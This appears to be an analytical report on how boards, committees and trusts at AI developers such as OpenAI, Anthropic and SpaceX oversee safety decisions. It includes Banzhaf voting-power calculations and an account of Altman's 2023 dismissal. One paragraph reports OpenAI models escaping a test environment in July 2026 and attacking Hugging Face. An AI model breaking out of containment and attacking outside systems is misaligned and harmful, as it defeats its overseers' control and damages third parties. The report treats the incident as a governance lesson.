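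Most of the longest-serving outside directors at Alphabet and Meta are not on the committees closest to AI risk. Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, and its three members have served on the board for ten, seven and four years. Meta's audit and privacy committee oversees compliance in generative AI, and its members have served on the board for seven, six and two years. Andreessen sits on Meta's risk and strategy committee, which weighs growth plans against risk. If long service affects safety decisions at these companies, it probably does so through the full board or private advice. No public account links a long-serving outside director at either company to a decision to release or delay an AI system.

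### Who can remove Elon Musk at SpaceX

SpaceX went public in June 2026, offering 555.6 million shares at $135 each, or about $75 billion in total (*Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). The buyers got Class A stock, which has one vote per share, while insiders have Class B stock, which has ten.

Besides his extra votes, Musk has protection against removal. *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026) quotes the clause in the registration statement that requires a majority of the Class B votes, "voting separately as a class", to remove him from the board or from his posts as chief executive and chairman. Public shareholders have no part in that vote. Musk has 93.6% of Class B, according to investingLive (2026), so he could not be removed without his own vote. Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*, a Reuters story,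 reported the same rule from an excerpt of the filing.

investingLive puts his total voting power at 85.1%, while Fortune (2026) puts it at 79%, with 42% of the equity. The difference matters little for his removal, which depends only on Class B shares.

Musk's protection from removal could also outlast his control of the company as a whole. Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) explains that Class B shares turn into Class A when their holders sell them, unless Musk is the buyer. If Musk sold nine-tenths of his Class B shares and the other insiders kept theirs, investingLive's figures imply that he would have only about 30% of the total vote, and less once the new public shares are counted. But he would still have about 59% of the remaining Class B shares, enough to block his own removal. A clause elsewhere in the charter might end the arrangement sooner.

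The clause takes away the SpaceX board's strongest power, which is to dismiss the chief executive. Alphabet's executives serve at the board's discretion, so its directors could in principle dismiss Pichai, though the founders could then replace the directors. SpaceX's directors could still vote to hold back one of xAI's models, but Musk has enough votes to replace them afterwards.

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026), in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance*, argue that this freedom should worry even Musk's most fervent admirers, though they acknowledge that many investors regard it as an advantage because they think so highly of his talents. The admirers' case has some force for safety decisions, since Musk could pause a profitable model without fear of losing his job. But nobody could make him pause one, and investors who trusted his judgement in 2026 would have no remedy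 if it later got worse.

Musk has led SpaceX since he founded it in 2002. The record should also include the other directors' start dates. These should be in SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), because US rules require a prospectus to give each director's period of service. The board's mean or median length of service would add little about Musk's own position, which doesn't depend on how long the other directors have served.

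### Mira Murati's vote at Thinking Machines Lab

Founders can also have extra votes on the board itself. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab. According to press reports in 2025, her vote as a director outweighs those of all the other directors combined.

Murati's reported power is more direct than Zuckerberg's. Meta's directors have one vote each, so the others could defeat Zuckerberg eleven to one at a meeting, and he would then have to use his shares to replace them. If the reports about Murati are right, she would win such a vote at the meeting itself. Her fellow directors could argue with her or resign, but they could not stop a release she wanted or force one she opposed.

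The company is private, so it doesn't publish a proxy statement. If it is a Delaware corporation, its charter would show whether her vote is weighted. Until someone checks the charter, a record of the board should mark her weighted vote as reported but unconfirmed.

### Seats for business partners and the state

Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, gained a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. It gave up the seat in July 2024, saying the new board had made enough progress that an observer was no longer necessary. Competition authorities in Europe and the United States were examining Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI at the time, and press accounts linked the departure to that scrutiny.

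Microsoft had a nonvoting observer at OpenAI's board meetings when OpenAI released GPT-4o and created its Safety and Security Committee, but no public evidence shows that the observer influenced either decision. The observer had no formal power over releases, whereas Zico Kolter, who also attends board meetings without a vote, has that power as chair of the committee. Microsoft could use its money and computing power to press OpenAI without attending board meetings.

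Chinese state bodies have bought small stakes, often about 1%, in subsidiaries of technology companies. These stakes, often called "golden shares", come with a right to appoint a director. In 2021, a state-backed investor took such a stake in a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and filled one of the subsidiary's three board seats. State investors later took similar stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba. Both companies develop large AI models, called Doubao at ByteDance and Qwen at Alibaba.

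A director of a subsidiary has no vote on the parent company's board. A researcher needs to find out which legal entity develops the model and which releases it before counting such a seat as part of a developer's safety oversight. The early stakes gave the Chinese state a say in businesses that distribute news and video, so their most likely purpose is control of content. No state-appointed director is publicly known to have delayed or blocked an AI system. Such influence would be hard to detect, because Chinese regulators can instruct a company without going through its board.

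### Hong Kong's nine-year cap and AI developers

Under rules that took effect in July 2025, Hong Kong's stock exchange stops treating directors as independent after nine years, but it is phasing in the limit for companies that already had long-serving directors. From a company's first annual meeting on or after July 1, 2028, directors past the limit may not make up a majority of its independent directors. From the first annual meeting on or after July 1, 2031, none of them may count as independent.

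The nine-year cap on independent directors applies to the Chinese AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax, which both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu dates from 2019 and MiniMax from 2021, so no director could reach nine years before 2028 at Zhipu or 2030 at MiniMax. Independent directors who joined at the listing will reach nine years in January 2035 if they stay, so the cap will probably first force a change around that year's annual meetings.

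Even then, the rule will not limit the founders, other executives or investors' representatives, because none of them sits as an independent director. If the rule had fully applied to Alphabet in 2026, Shriram, Doerr, Hennessy and Ferguson would have lost their independent status, leaving three independent directors out of ten. At Meta, only Andreessen would have lost his.

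## Finding which safety decisions reach the board

A director can influence a release only by taking part when the decision comes before the board or one of its committees, or by helping to choose the chief executive who makes it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives run the release process under written safety policies, and directors are involved at a few points. The choice of chief executive affects every later decision, including many that the board never hears about. But it gives directors little control over any single launch, since they are unlikely to dismiss a chief executive over one they dislike.

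### How to trace a release decision

It is best to start with one model and one date. A developer may decide separately whether to train a model, whether to let employees use it, whether to give it to selected customers and whether to sell it to everyone. The relevant policy is the one in force on the chosen date. Anthropic put five versions of its safety policy into effect between February and July 2026, so the latest text may not describe how the company approved an earlier model.

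The investigator can then follow the decision forward from the test results:

1. Who ran the safety tests, and who received the results?
2. Who judged whether the results crossed a danger threshold in the company's policy?
3. Who judged whether the safeguards were good enough?
4. Who gave final approval, and did anyone else have to agree?
5. Who could still have stopped the release, and until when?
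6. Who could have granted an exception to the policy?

Each person or body then gets one of four labels: "decides", "consulted", "informed" or "can stop". The last is for a body that may intervene but whose consent isn't needed. If a committee can only stop a release, the launch goes ahead unless the committee acts in time, whereas a release that needs its approval has to wait.

The record should also show when each body received the papers and who sent them. If a committee has the formal power to decide but first sees the test results on the morning of the launch, it is in practice only being informed. The record should date exceptions too. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that the decision-maker and the reasons for any override should be recorded before the release, so that a chief executive can't go ahead first and explain later.

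For OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026, the procedure gives roughly this result:

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses the risks | Technical staff and the Safety Advisory Group | Technical staff, including the Frontier Red Team |
| Decides for management | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Must also approve | The SSC, on "safety and security" matters | The board and the trust, but only for certain Risk Reports |
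| Can stop a release | The SSC and the PBC's board | The board |
| Informed | The SSC's chair, as an observer at the PBC's board meetings | The trust, through regular briefings |

### OpenAI's route through the Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, is its policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes management's decision. The framework predates OpenAI's restructuring, so it does not reflect the split between the Foundation and the public benefit corporation (PBC), as the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) points out. Anyone who read only the framework would miss the most important check on management, the Foundation's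 Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

The SSC began with much less power. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Its members were four directors, including Altman, and five technical managers. The managers included the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security, so the committee was partly reviewing its own members' work.

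In September 2024, Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter became its chair. The committee had previously advised the board, but Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, reported that it could now supervise safety evaluations and had its own power to delay launches until OpenAI dealt with the committee's concerns.

The agreements with the attorneys general in October 2025 made that power harder to take away. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the Foundation to give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. Under the same memorandum, the SSC can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds, so management can't defeat an objection by showing that it followed the framework. Kolter told the Associated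 Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

The memorandum also provides for a contract between the PBC and the Foundation that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether each release needs the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee objects. In court testimony in May 2026, Kolter mentioned a "final review" of models, which suggests that the committee routinely reviews at least some models before launch.

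The SSC's authority comes from a written resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on September 15, 2024, and the same board could presumably narrow that authority after notifying the attorney general. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards in July 2026. If nobody else has left, the Foundation then had ten directors, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board in September, which brought its total to eleven, two more than the earlier table lists. If the SSC often blocked profitable releases, it would depend on the nine directors who sit on both boards to leave its powers alone.

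### The duty to consider only the mission

On safety and security, the charter of OpenAI's PBC requires directors to consider only the company's mission, instead of balancing interests as they usually would. It forbids them to consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The same rule covers the SSC's decisions.

The rule matters partly because the Foundation is a large shareholder. It received about 26% of OpenAI in the restructuring, a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Halting a major release could therefore cost the Foundation a lot of money, and its directors on the SSC must ignore that possible loss.

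But the rule does not require caution. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely believe that releasing a model early serves that mission, because it would speed up medical research or because a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead. A director could also argue that the Foundation needs money to pursue the mission, which would indirectly bring financial interests back into the decision.

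OpenAI also has not said publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" matter. Kolter takes a broad view, which includes weapons, cyberattacks and chatbots' effects on users' mental health. Management may take a narrower one. Not For Private Gain asks whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Similar doubts could arise over a decision to shorten testing to have a product ready for a sales event. If management treats such a decision as commercial, directors may weigh profits in the usual way and the SSC may never see it. Whoever classifies the decision therefore has some of the power that the agreements meant to give the committee. The unpublished contract may specify who classifies decisions.

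### Anthropic's route through its two officers

Two executives make the final decision at Anthropic in most cases. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models, its safeguards and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Sharma writes that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the resulting plans. Jared Kaplan became the Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. If he still holds the post, both decision-makers are co-founders with votes in the Founder LLC.

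The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must both approve a Risk Report when Anthropic justifies going ahead with a marginal-risk argument, which claims that its models add little to the danger other developers' models already create. Sharma describes the trigger as a case that "relies heavily" on marginal risk, while GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 version, describes it as a decision based partly on marginal risk. This difference could determine whether directors get a vote, so an investigator should use the wording of the version in force at the time of the decision.

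Management writes the report, so it also has considerable control over whether the trigger applies. Suppose a model could help attackers break into hospitals' computers, and two competitors already sell models nearly as capable. If executives argued that the competitors' models make this one acceptable, they would need approval from the board and the trust. They would not need it if they argued that Anthropic's safeguards are strong enough on their own. Directors who disagreed about the safeguards could still intervene, but they would have to raise the matter themselves.

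The joint approval gives the trust something close to a narrow veto. This power comes from a voluntary policy that Anthropic has revised repeatedly, while the trust's right to elect directors is in the company's charter. Approving a Risk Report is also different from approving a release, because one report can cover all the models Anthropic has deployed. The rules for updates on individual models, which Anthropic changed in May 2026, should show what happens when a new model arrives between reports.

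Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee the safety and security of the company's models, a weaker role than the SSC's. The committee has no publicly reported power to halt a release by itself, so a record should list it as overseeing releases unless its charter gives it more power. The full board can still overrule the chief executive, as at any Delaware company.

Since April 29, 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the trust regularly, according to the company's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval of the reviewers. These rights let the trustees question management's evidence without having to take a position on the release itself.

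Before the policy was rewritten in February 2026, the two officers had to share any decision to go ahead with both the board and the trust before acting on it. The board also had to consult the trust before changing the policy. An investigator should check whether both duties remain in the current version. The trust agreement may contain other duties to notify the trustees. Sharma cites it as an exhibit to the October 2026 registration statement, so it is public, although other accounts of the listing did not mention it. The agreement should also resolve the questions about trustees' votes and renewals that earlier documents left open.

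Outside investors would find it hard to enforce the trust agreement if Anthropic ignored it. Sharma reports that an investor or group must hold at least 10% of a defined set of voting shares for a year before suing, and must keep that stake until the case ends. Trustees, the company and the Founder LLC have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

### Why electing directors is slower than approving releases

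Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors to be accountable at "key junctures" with consequences far beyond Anthropic. But the trust's main power, electing directors, works slowly compared with the power to veto a decision. Trustees who object to a release would first have to learn of it, then persuade their directors or find new ones. Those directors would need to win a board vote and possibly replace the chief executive.

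The trust took about 17 months to fill the majority of seats it was entitled to, and Jay Kreps' seat was then empty for about five months or longer. Anthropic put a new version of its safety policy into effect during that vacancy. A release might need a decision within days, much less time than either delay lasted.

Electing directors gives a trust wider influence than approving releases. Directors vote on budgets, executive pay and the choice of chief executive, which all affect safety even if nobody calls them safety decisions. Executives may also avoid plans that they expect the trust's directors to oppose. The power to approve releases is better suited to stopping a particular model, but electing directors can do more to change how a company behaves over several years.

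### Google DeepMind, Meta and the White House accord

Google DeepMind and Meta keep release decisions further from their parent companies' boards. Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils review the plans for models that approach a danger threshold. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from 2025, lets a leadership team approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Neither document requires directors to approve a release. Newer versions may differ, so an investigator should check the version in force when the model was released. Alphabet's risk and compliance committee and Meta's audit and privacy committee oversee risk more generally, but that role alone does not give them a vote on a model.

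The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026, also calls for a board committee, along with internal controls and an outside auditor. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company could set up a committee that only receives reports and still claim to have kept its promise. The record for each signatory should therefore show whether the committee can delay a release, who chooses its members and whether the auditor reports to it directly.

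### How safety decisions bypass the board

Directors may hear about a release too late to change it. By the time they receive the board papers, the company may have promised the model to customers and reserved the computing power to run it. A delay then means missing a revenue target, and directors have little time to check whether management's safety case is sound. Sharma suggests that the finance chief should work out the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. If the company could not afford the delay, its power to pause would have little practical use.

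Management also controls most of what directors know. Kolter is entitled to the information the PBC's directors regularly receive, and to anything else they receive about AI safety. But that clause doesn't automatically entitle him to a warning that management never passed to those directors. The SSC can ask for more, and Kolter has testified that it has, but its members first have to know there is something to ask about.

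Even honest executives have to interpret uncertain results before they report them. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Directors who received only the conclusion would not know how close the decision had been. They are less likely to miss this if they also see the staff's disagreements and can speak to the people who ran the tests. Anthropic lets employees report possible breaches of its policy, and a researcher should find out whether those reports can reach directors without going through the executives concerned.

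Part-time directors have little capacity to check such evidence themselves. The Not For Private Gain campaign found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, one of the campaign's authors, had told the Associated Press a year earlier that the SSC's value would depend partly on hiring staff, so these are not independent opinions. But the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, gave the criticism some support when he testified that the Foundation had no staff dedicated to AI safety research and called it a "grantmaking organization".

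The California memorandum requires the PBC to supply the Foundation with staff and resources without charge, and if the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. Employees borrowed from the PBC could explain technical results to the SSC, but they might hesitate to criticize managers they will work for again. Staff the Foundation hired itself would not have that problem.

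A model can also cause harm before anyone decides whether to release it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop it. The models crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, after a repair. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about any of this before the attack. The power to halt releases would not have helped, because the decisions that mattered were about testing.

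On paper, the SSC's oversight extends to such tests, since it covers the "development and deployment" of models. The Preparedness Framework also applies to models that OpenAI uses internally. But in May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and European rules. Not For Private Gain reports that this policy mostly covers models released outside the company, and that OpenAI risks penalties under California law for breaching it. Those penalties therefore give managers little reason to bring internal use to the board. A record of public launches alone would miss decisions about internal use, so it should also include the start of large training runs, the first use of a model by employees, and any test that gives a model access to the internet.

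## Calculating how much a vote on the board counts

A director's share of the votes is a poor guide to how often that director can change a decision. A shareholder with 49.9% of the votes always loses to one with 50.1%, and a chief executive who breaks ties gains a lot of power when a seat is empty. The Banzhaf measure of a member's power is the share of all the ways the other members could vote in which that member's vote would decide the result.

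### Seven directors with one vote each

The lawyer John Banzhaf set out the measure in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*, a 1965 article in the Rutgers Law Review. According to Macmillan's *Suggested Readings*, he used it to show that the weighted votes on a county board in Nassau, New York, were unfair. Lionel Penrose had published the same idea in 1946. Banzhaf applied the measure to the US Electoral College in *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (1968).

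We calculate how much a board member's vote counts by listing every way the other members could vote. We then count the cases in which the motion passes if the member votes yes and fails if the member votes no, and divide by the total number of cases.

On a board of seven, a motion needs four votes to pass, so a director's vote changes the result only if the other six split three against three. Those six can vote yes or no in 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Three of them vote yes and three vote no in (6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 20 of those combinations, so each director is pivotal in 20 of 64 cases, or 31.25%.

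The seven figures add up to more than 100% because several directors can be pivotal in the same vote. If a motion passes by four to three, any one of the four could have defeated it. Some writers rescale the figures to add up to 100%, which gives each director 14.3%, so readers need to check which version a source uses.

### A vacant seat and a chief executive who breaks ties

In October 2026, one of Anthropic's seven board seats was vacant, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break ties. The other five directors' votes could combine in 32 ways.

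| Yes votes among the other five | Number of ways | If Amodei votes yes | If Amodei votes no | Is he pivotal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Fails 1–5 | Fails 0–6 | No |
| 1 | 5 | Fails 2–4 | Fails 1–5 | No |
| 2 | 10 | Ties 3–3, and he passes it | Fails 2–4 | Yes |
| 3 | 10 | Passes 4–2 | Ties 3–3, and he defeats it | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | Passes 5–1 | Passes 4–2 | No |
| 5 | 1 | Passes 6–0 | Passes 5–1 | No |

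Amodei was therefore pivotal in 20 of 32 cases, or 62.5%.

The count for any other director depends on how Amodei votes. If he votes yes, the motion needs two more votes, so the director is pivotal when exactly one of the remaining four votes yes, which can happen in four ways. If he votes no, the motion needs four of the other five directors, so the director is pivotal when exactly three of the remaining four vote yes, which can also happen in four ways. The director is therefore pivotal in 8 of 32 cases, or 25%.

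With every seat filled, each of the seven directors would be pivotal 31.25% of the time. The vacancy doubled Amodei's figure and cut everyone else's by a fifth. In effect, the tie rule gave him the vote of the empty seat, which the trust had the right to fill. The figures would be the same on a full six-member board where one director had two votes, like the invented director Dunn. Dunn has twice as many votes as each colleague but is pivotal two and a half times as often.

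*Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* describes a related measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, which treats members as joining a coalition one at a time and counts the orders in which each member is pivotal. The paper explains that the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices can give different results. Here they agree after rescaling, and both give Amodei a third of the total power.

The vacancy probably lasted until shortly before Anthropic's listing on November 19, because Financial Express, drawing on the draft prospectus, named only six directors in early November. On the day of the listing, The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that the trust's share elects four of seven directors, but this describes the trust's right and does not establish that it had filled the seat.

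Whether the tie rule survived the listing is also unconfirmed, and loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again immediately before the offering. Until someone checks the charter that took effect at the listing, the 62.5% figure applies only to October.

Special approval rules can also give one director extra power. Earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required approval from either the director elected by preferred shareholders or 61% of all directors on certain matters listed in an unpublished agreement. On a full board, 61% means five of seven. If those matters also needed an ordinary majority, the investors' director decided the outcome whenever three or four of the other six voted yes. That happens in 35 of the 64 ways the other six can vote, or 54.7%, compared with 15 of 64, or 23.4%, for each other director. loops found no such rule in the September 2026 charter.

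### Directors who vote together

Directors who always vote the same way can be treated as one voter. A united group of four on a board of seven decides every vote, so it has 100% of the voting power and the other three directors have none.

A united group of three is almost as strong if the other four directors decide separately. It loses only when all four oppose it, and it is pivotal in 14 of 16 cases, or 87.5%. If three of those four also unite, the board has two groups of three and one separate director. Any two of these parties make a majority, so each is pivotal when the other two disagree. That happens in two of four cases, so the separate director has the same power as each group, 50%.

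This is why the appointment of Anthropic's seventh director matters so much. The trust and the nominating committee must agree on who it is. The table shows how often each group of directors would be pivotal if its members always voted together.

| The seventh seat | General shareholders' three | Trust's three | Seventh director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacant, and Amodei breaks ties | 100% | 0% | None |
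| Vacant, and ties defeat the motion | 50% | 50% | None |
| Filled by someone who votes separately | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Filled by someone who always votes with the trust's three | 0% | 100%, as a group of four | In the trust's group |
| Filled by someone who always votes with the general shareholders' three | 100%, as a group of four | 0% | In the shareholders' group |

If the seat were left empty, the trust's directors could therefore lose all their voting power, even though the two sides were equal in number. These are extreme cases, because directors need not vote with whoever chose them. Reed Hastings might well agree with Amodei more often than with another of the trust's choices.

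Committees can give people power that they lack on the full board. Of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors, only Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano aren't also on the PBC's board. If all 11 vote separately, each is pivotal in 252 of the 1,024 ways the other ten can vote, or 24.6%. If the other nine vote together, Kolter and Christiano are never pivotal. On the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which has five members if nobody has left, they need only one more vote for a majority. If they vote as a pair and the other three vote separately, the pair is pivotal in six of eight cases, or 75%.

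### One member who outvotes the rest

A director with one vote more than all the others together decides alone. If six directors have one vote each and a seventh has seven, the seventh is pivotal in all 64 combinations of the other six directors' votes, and the others are never pivotal. Mira Murati would be in this position at Thinking Machines Lab if the reports about her vote are right.

The Founder LLC has the same power over Anthropic's general shareholder votes. Its 50.1% of the votes gives it a Banzhaf figure of 100%, and the holders of the other 49.9% have a figure of zero even if they all vote together. Inside the LLC, the seven co-founders have equal votes, so each is pivotal in 31.25% of cases. If Dario and Daniela Amodei always voted together and the other five voted separately, the pair would be pivotal in 62.5% of cases.

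At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin each have more than a quarter of the votes, and everyone else has 47.3%. If the other shareholders voted as one, any two of the three parties would have a majority, so each party would be decisive in the 50% of cases where the other two disagreed. The outside shareholders would have no more power than Brin, despite having almost twice as many votes. In reality they rarely all agree, so they have even less power.

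### Why the wording of a motion can decide a release

If a reform turns one of seven directors into a non-voting observer, a motion still needs four votes, the smallest majority of six. Each remaining director is pivotal when exactly three of the other five vote yes, which happens in 10 of 32 cases, or 31.25%, the same as with seven voting directors.

With six directors instead of seven, ties are possible, and a tie defeats the motion. Seven directors can vote in 128 ways, and the motion passes in 64 of them, or half. Six directors can vote in 64 ways. The motion passes in 22 of these, or 34.4%, and another 20 are ties.

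Whether taking away a vote makes the board more cautious depends on what happens if the motion fails. Suppose three directors want to release a model and three want to delay it. A motion to release the model fails, and the model stays inside the company. But if management already has authority to release the model and the motion is to delay it, that motion also fails, and the release goes ahead. Taking away a vote therefore favors whatever will happen without a board decision.

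The growth of OpenAI's SSC shows the same effect in reverse. It apparently had four members before Christiano joined. Assuming that it decides by simple majority and its chair can't break ties, each member was pivotal in three of the eight ways the other three could vote, or 37.5%. With five members, the figure is six of 16, also 37.5%. But a motion to halt a release would pass in only five of the 16 ways four members could vote, compared with half of the ways five could. Christiano's arrival therefore made releases easier to stop if they went ahead unless the committee objected, but easier to approve if each one needed the committee's approval, because a two–two tie would previously have blocked it.

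A reform that removes more than one vote should also specify the new threshold for passing a motion. If two of seven directors lose their votes, a simple majority of the remaining five is three, and a motion passes in half of the 32 possible combinations of yes and no votes. If the rules still require four votes, it passes in only six of the 32, or 18.75%.

A director's absence can have a different effect from an abstention. Suppose Anthropic's six directors voted on whether to dismiss Amodei as chief executive, and he lost his extra vote because of his conflict of interest. A motion normally needs a majority of the directors present. If Amodei left the meeting, three of the five remaining directors could dismiss him. If he stayed and abstained, dismissal would need four votes because six directors would be present.

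### What the calculation omits

The Banzhaf measure counts only formal votes. A non-voting observer, such as Kolter on the PBC's board, scores zero but may persuade several directors who can vote. A director who understands the test results may sway colleagues who don't, even though they all have the same score.

The calculation also leaves out control over whether and when the board votes. If an executive keeps a release off the agenda, no director can be pivotal. The chair may be able to schedule a vote for a day when an opponent is away.

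Directors may also consider what will happen after a vote. Anthropic's trustees have no votes on the board, but directors may vote more cautiously if the trustees can remove them. A director can also threaten to resign, and colleagues who fear the publicity may give way even if they don't need that director's vote.

Finally, the measure gives every motion equal weight, but a director may vote independently on dozens of minor matters and still side with management on a release worth billions of dollars. A Cornell University professor quoted in the Associated Press's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) expects the real test of Anthropic's structure to come when public benefit becomes costly.

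### Real votes are not random

Counting every combination of votes equally means assuming that each of the other directors tosses a fair coin. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* makes the standard objection that real voters don't behave this way. Directors share information and often opinions, and management usually proposes motions it expects to pass. If each of six directors independently had a 90% chance of voting yes, they would split three–three 1.5% of the time (20 × 0.9³ × 0.1³), compared with 31.25% if they tossed fair coins.

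Defenders of the Banzhaf value usually reply that it describes the voting rules, not how people behave under them. This makes it useful for comparing two sets of rules without guessing who will hold the seats. Walther's *An Analysis of Weighted Voting Systems Using the Banzhaf Value* reports that New York's courts accepted it as a measure of voting power.

The Anthropic example gives this reply some support. If every director independently had a 90% chance of voting yes, Amodei would have been pivotal in 8.1% of votes and each colleague in 3.2%. Both figures are much lower than before, but he would still have been pivotal two and a half times as often as each colleague. The ratio is the same for any shared probability *p* between zero and one, because his chance of being pivotal is 10*p*²(1 − *p*)² and each colleague's is 4*p*²(1 − *p*)².

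The ratio no longer holds once directors vote in groups, so the calculation is worth doing twice, first with every director voting separately and then with the most plausible alliances. For the trust's three directors in October 2026, the first calculation gives 25% each, and the second could give 0%.

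## Looking for influence in what boards have done

The clearest public evidence that insulated directors have changed decisions at an AI developer comes from OpenAI. Its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and the chair of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has testified that the committee delayed some models.

To judge whether a director had influence, a researcher has to ask what the director did, what changed afterwards, and whether management would have done the same anyway. The last question is usually the hardest, because outsiders rarely know what managers had already decided.

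### How to rank the evidence

From strongest to weakest, the evidence about a board's decisions comes in five kinds:

1. **Board minutes and sworn testimony.** A secretary usually writes minutes soon after a meeting, before anyone knows how the decision will turn out. Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, and opposing lawyers can question them.
2. **Filings.** Investors can sue a company over false statements in a securities filing. A complaint that opens a lawsuit is weaker, because it contains only one side's allegations.
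3. **Statements by named people.** A former director who talks to a journalist risks his or her reputation but faces no cross-examination.
4. **Anonymous reports.** Readers can't judge the source's motives or how much the source saw.
5. **Inference from silence.** If a company announces a pause without mentioning its directors, they may have ordered it, approved it or heard about it on the news.

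The ranking is only a starting point, because a witness under oath may be repeating what other people said. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that the board had heard reports that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had called employees to complain of an "evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Her testimony is good evidence that directors heard such reports, but weaker evidence that the calls took place.

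### How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. The sitting directors chose new members, and investors had no say in the choice.

| Director | Connection to OpenAI | Part in the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Co-founder and chief executive | Lost his job and board seat |
| Greg Brockman | Co-founder, president and chair of the board | Lost the chair, then resigned |
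| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist | Supported it |
| Adam D'Angelo | Outside director since 2018 | Supported it |
| Tasha McCauley | Outside director since 2018 | Supported it |
| Helen Toner | Outside director since 2021 | Supported it |

With all six directors voting, a motion needed four votes. If Altman and Brockman would both have voted no, all four of the other directors had to vote yes, so the three outside directors could not have won without Sutskever. He was an executive and co-founder of the company, so insulation from investors only partly explains the result.

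Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He was a witness in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another co-founder, accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. Before the dismissal, Sutskever had compiled about 70 pages of memos on Altman and Brockman from internal messages and personnel documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The New Yorker. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, adds that Sutskever feared Altman and sent the material as disappearing messages. The public can therefore read only descriptions of the main written case against Altman.

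Management would not have made this decision without the board. The directors removed a chief executive who wanted to stay, and most of the company's staff wanted to keep him. It is harder to say whether safety had much to do with his removal.

### Was the dismissal about safety?

In its announcement, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the reason was a lack of trust and not AI safety, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. She later told SRF, in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, that directors were not getting the information they needed to make sure the company was doing the right thing. The two statements are compatible, because directors who can't believe what they hear about safety reviews can't properly judge any release, even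 if they have no objection to the model under review.

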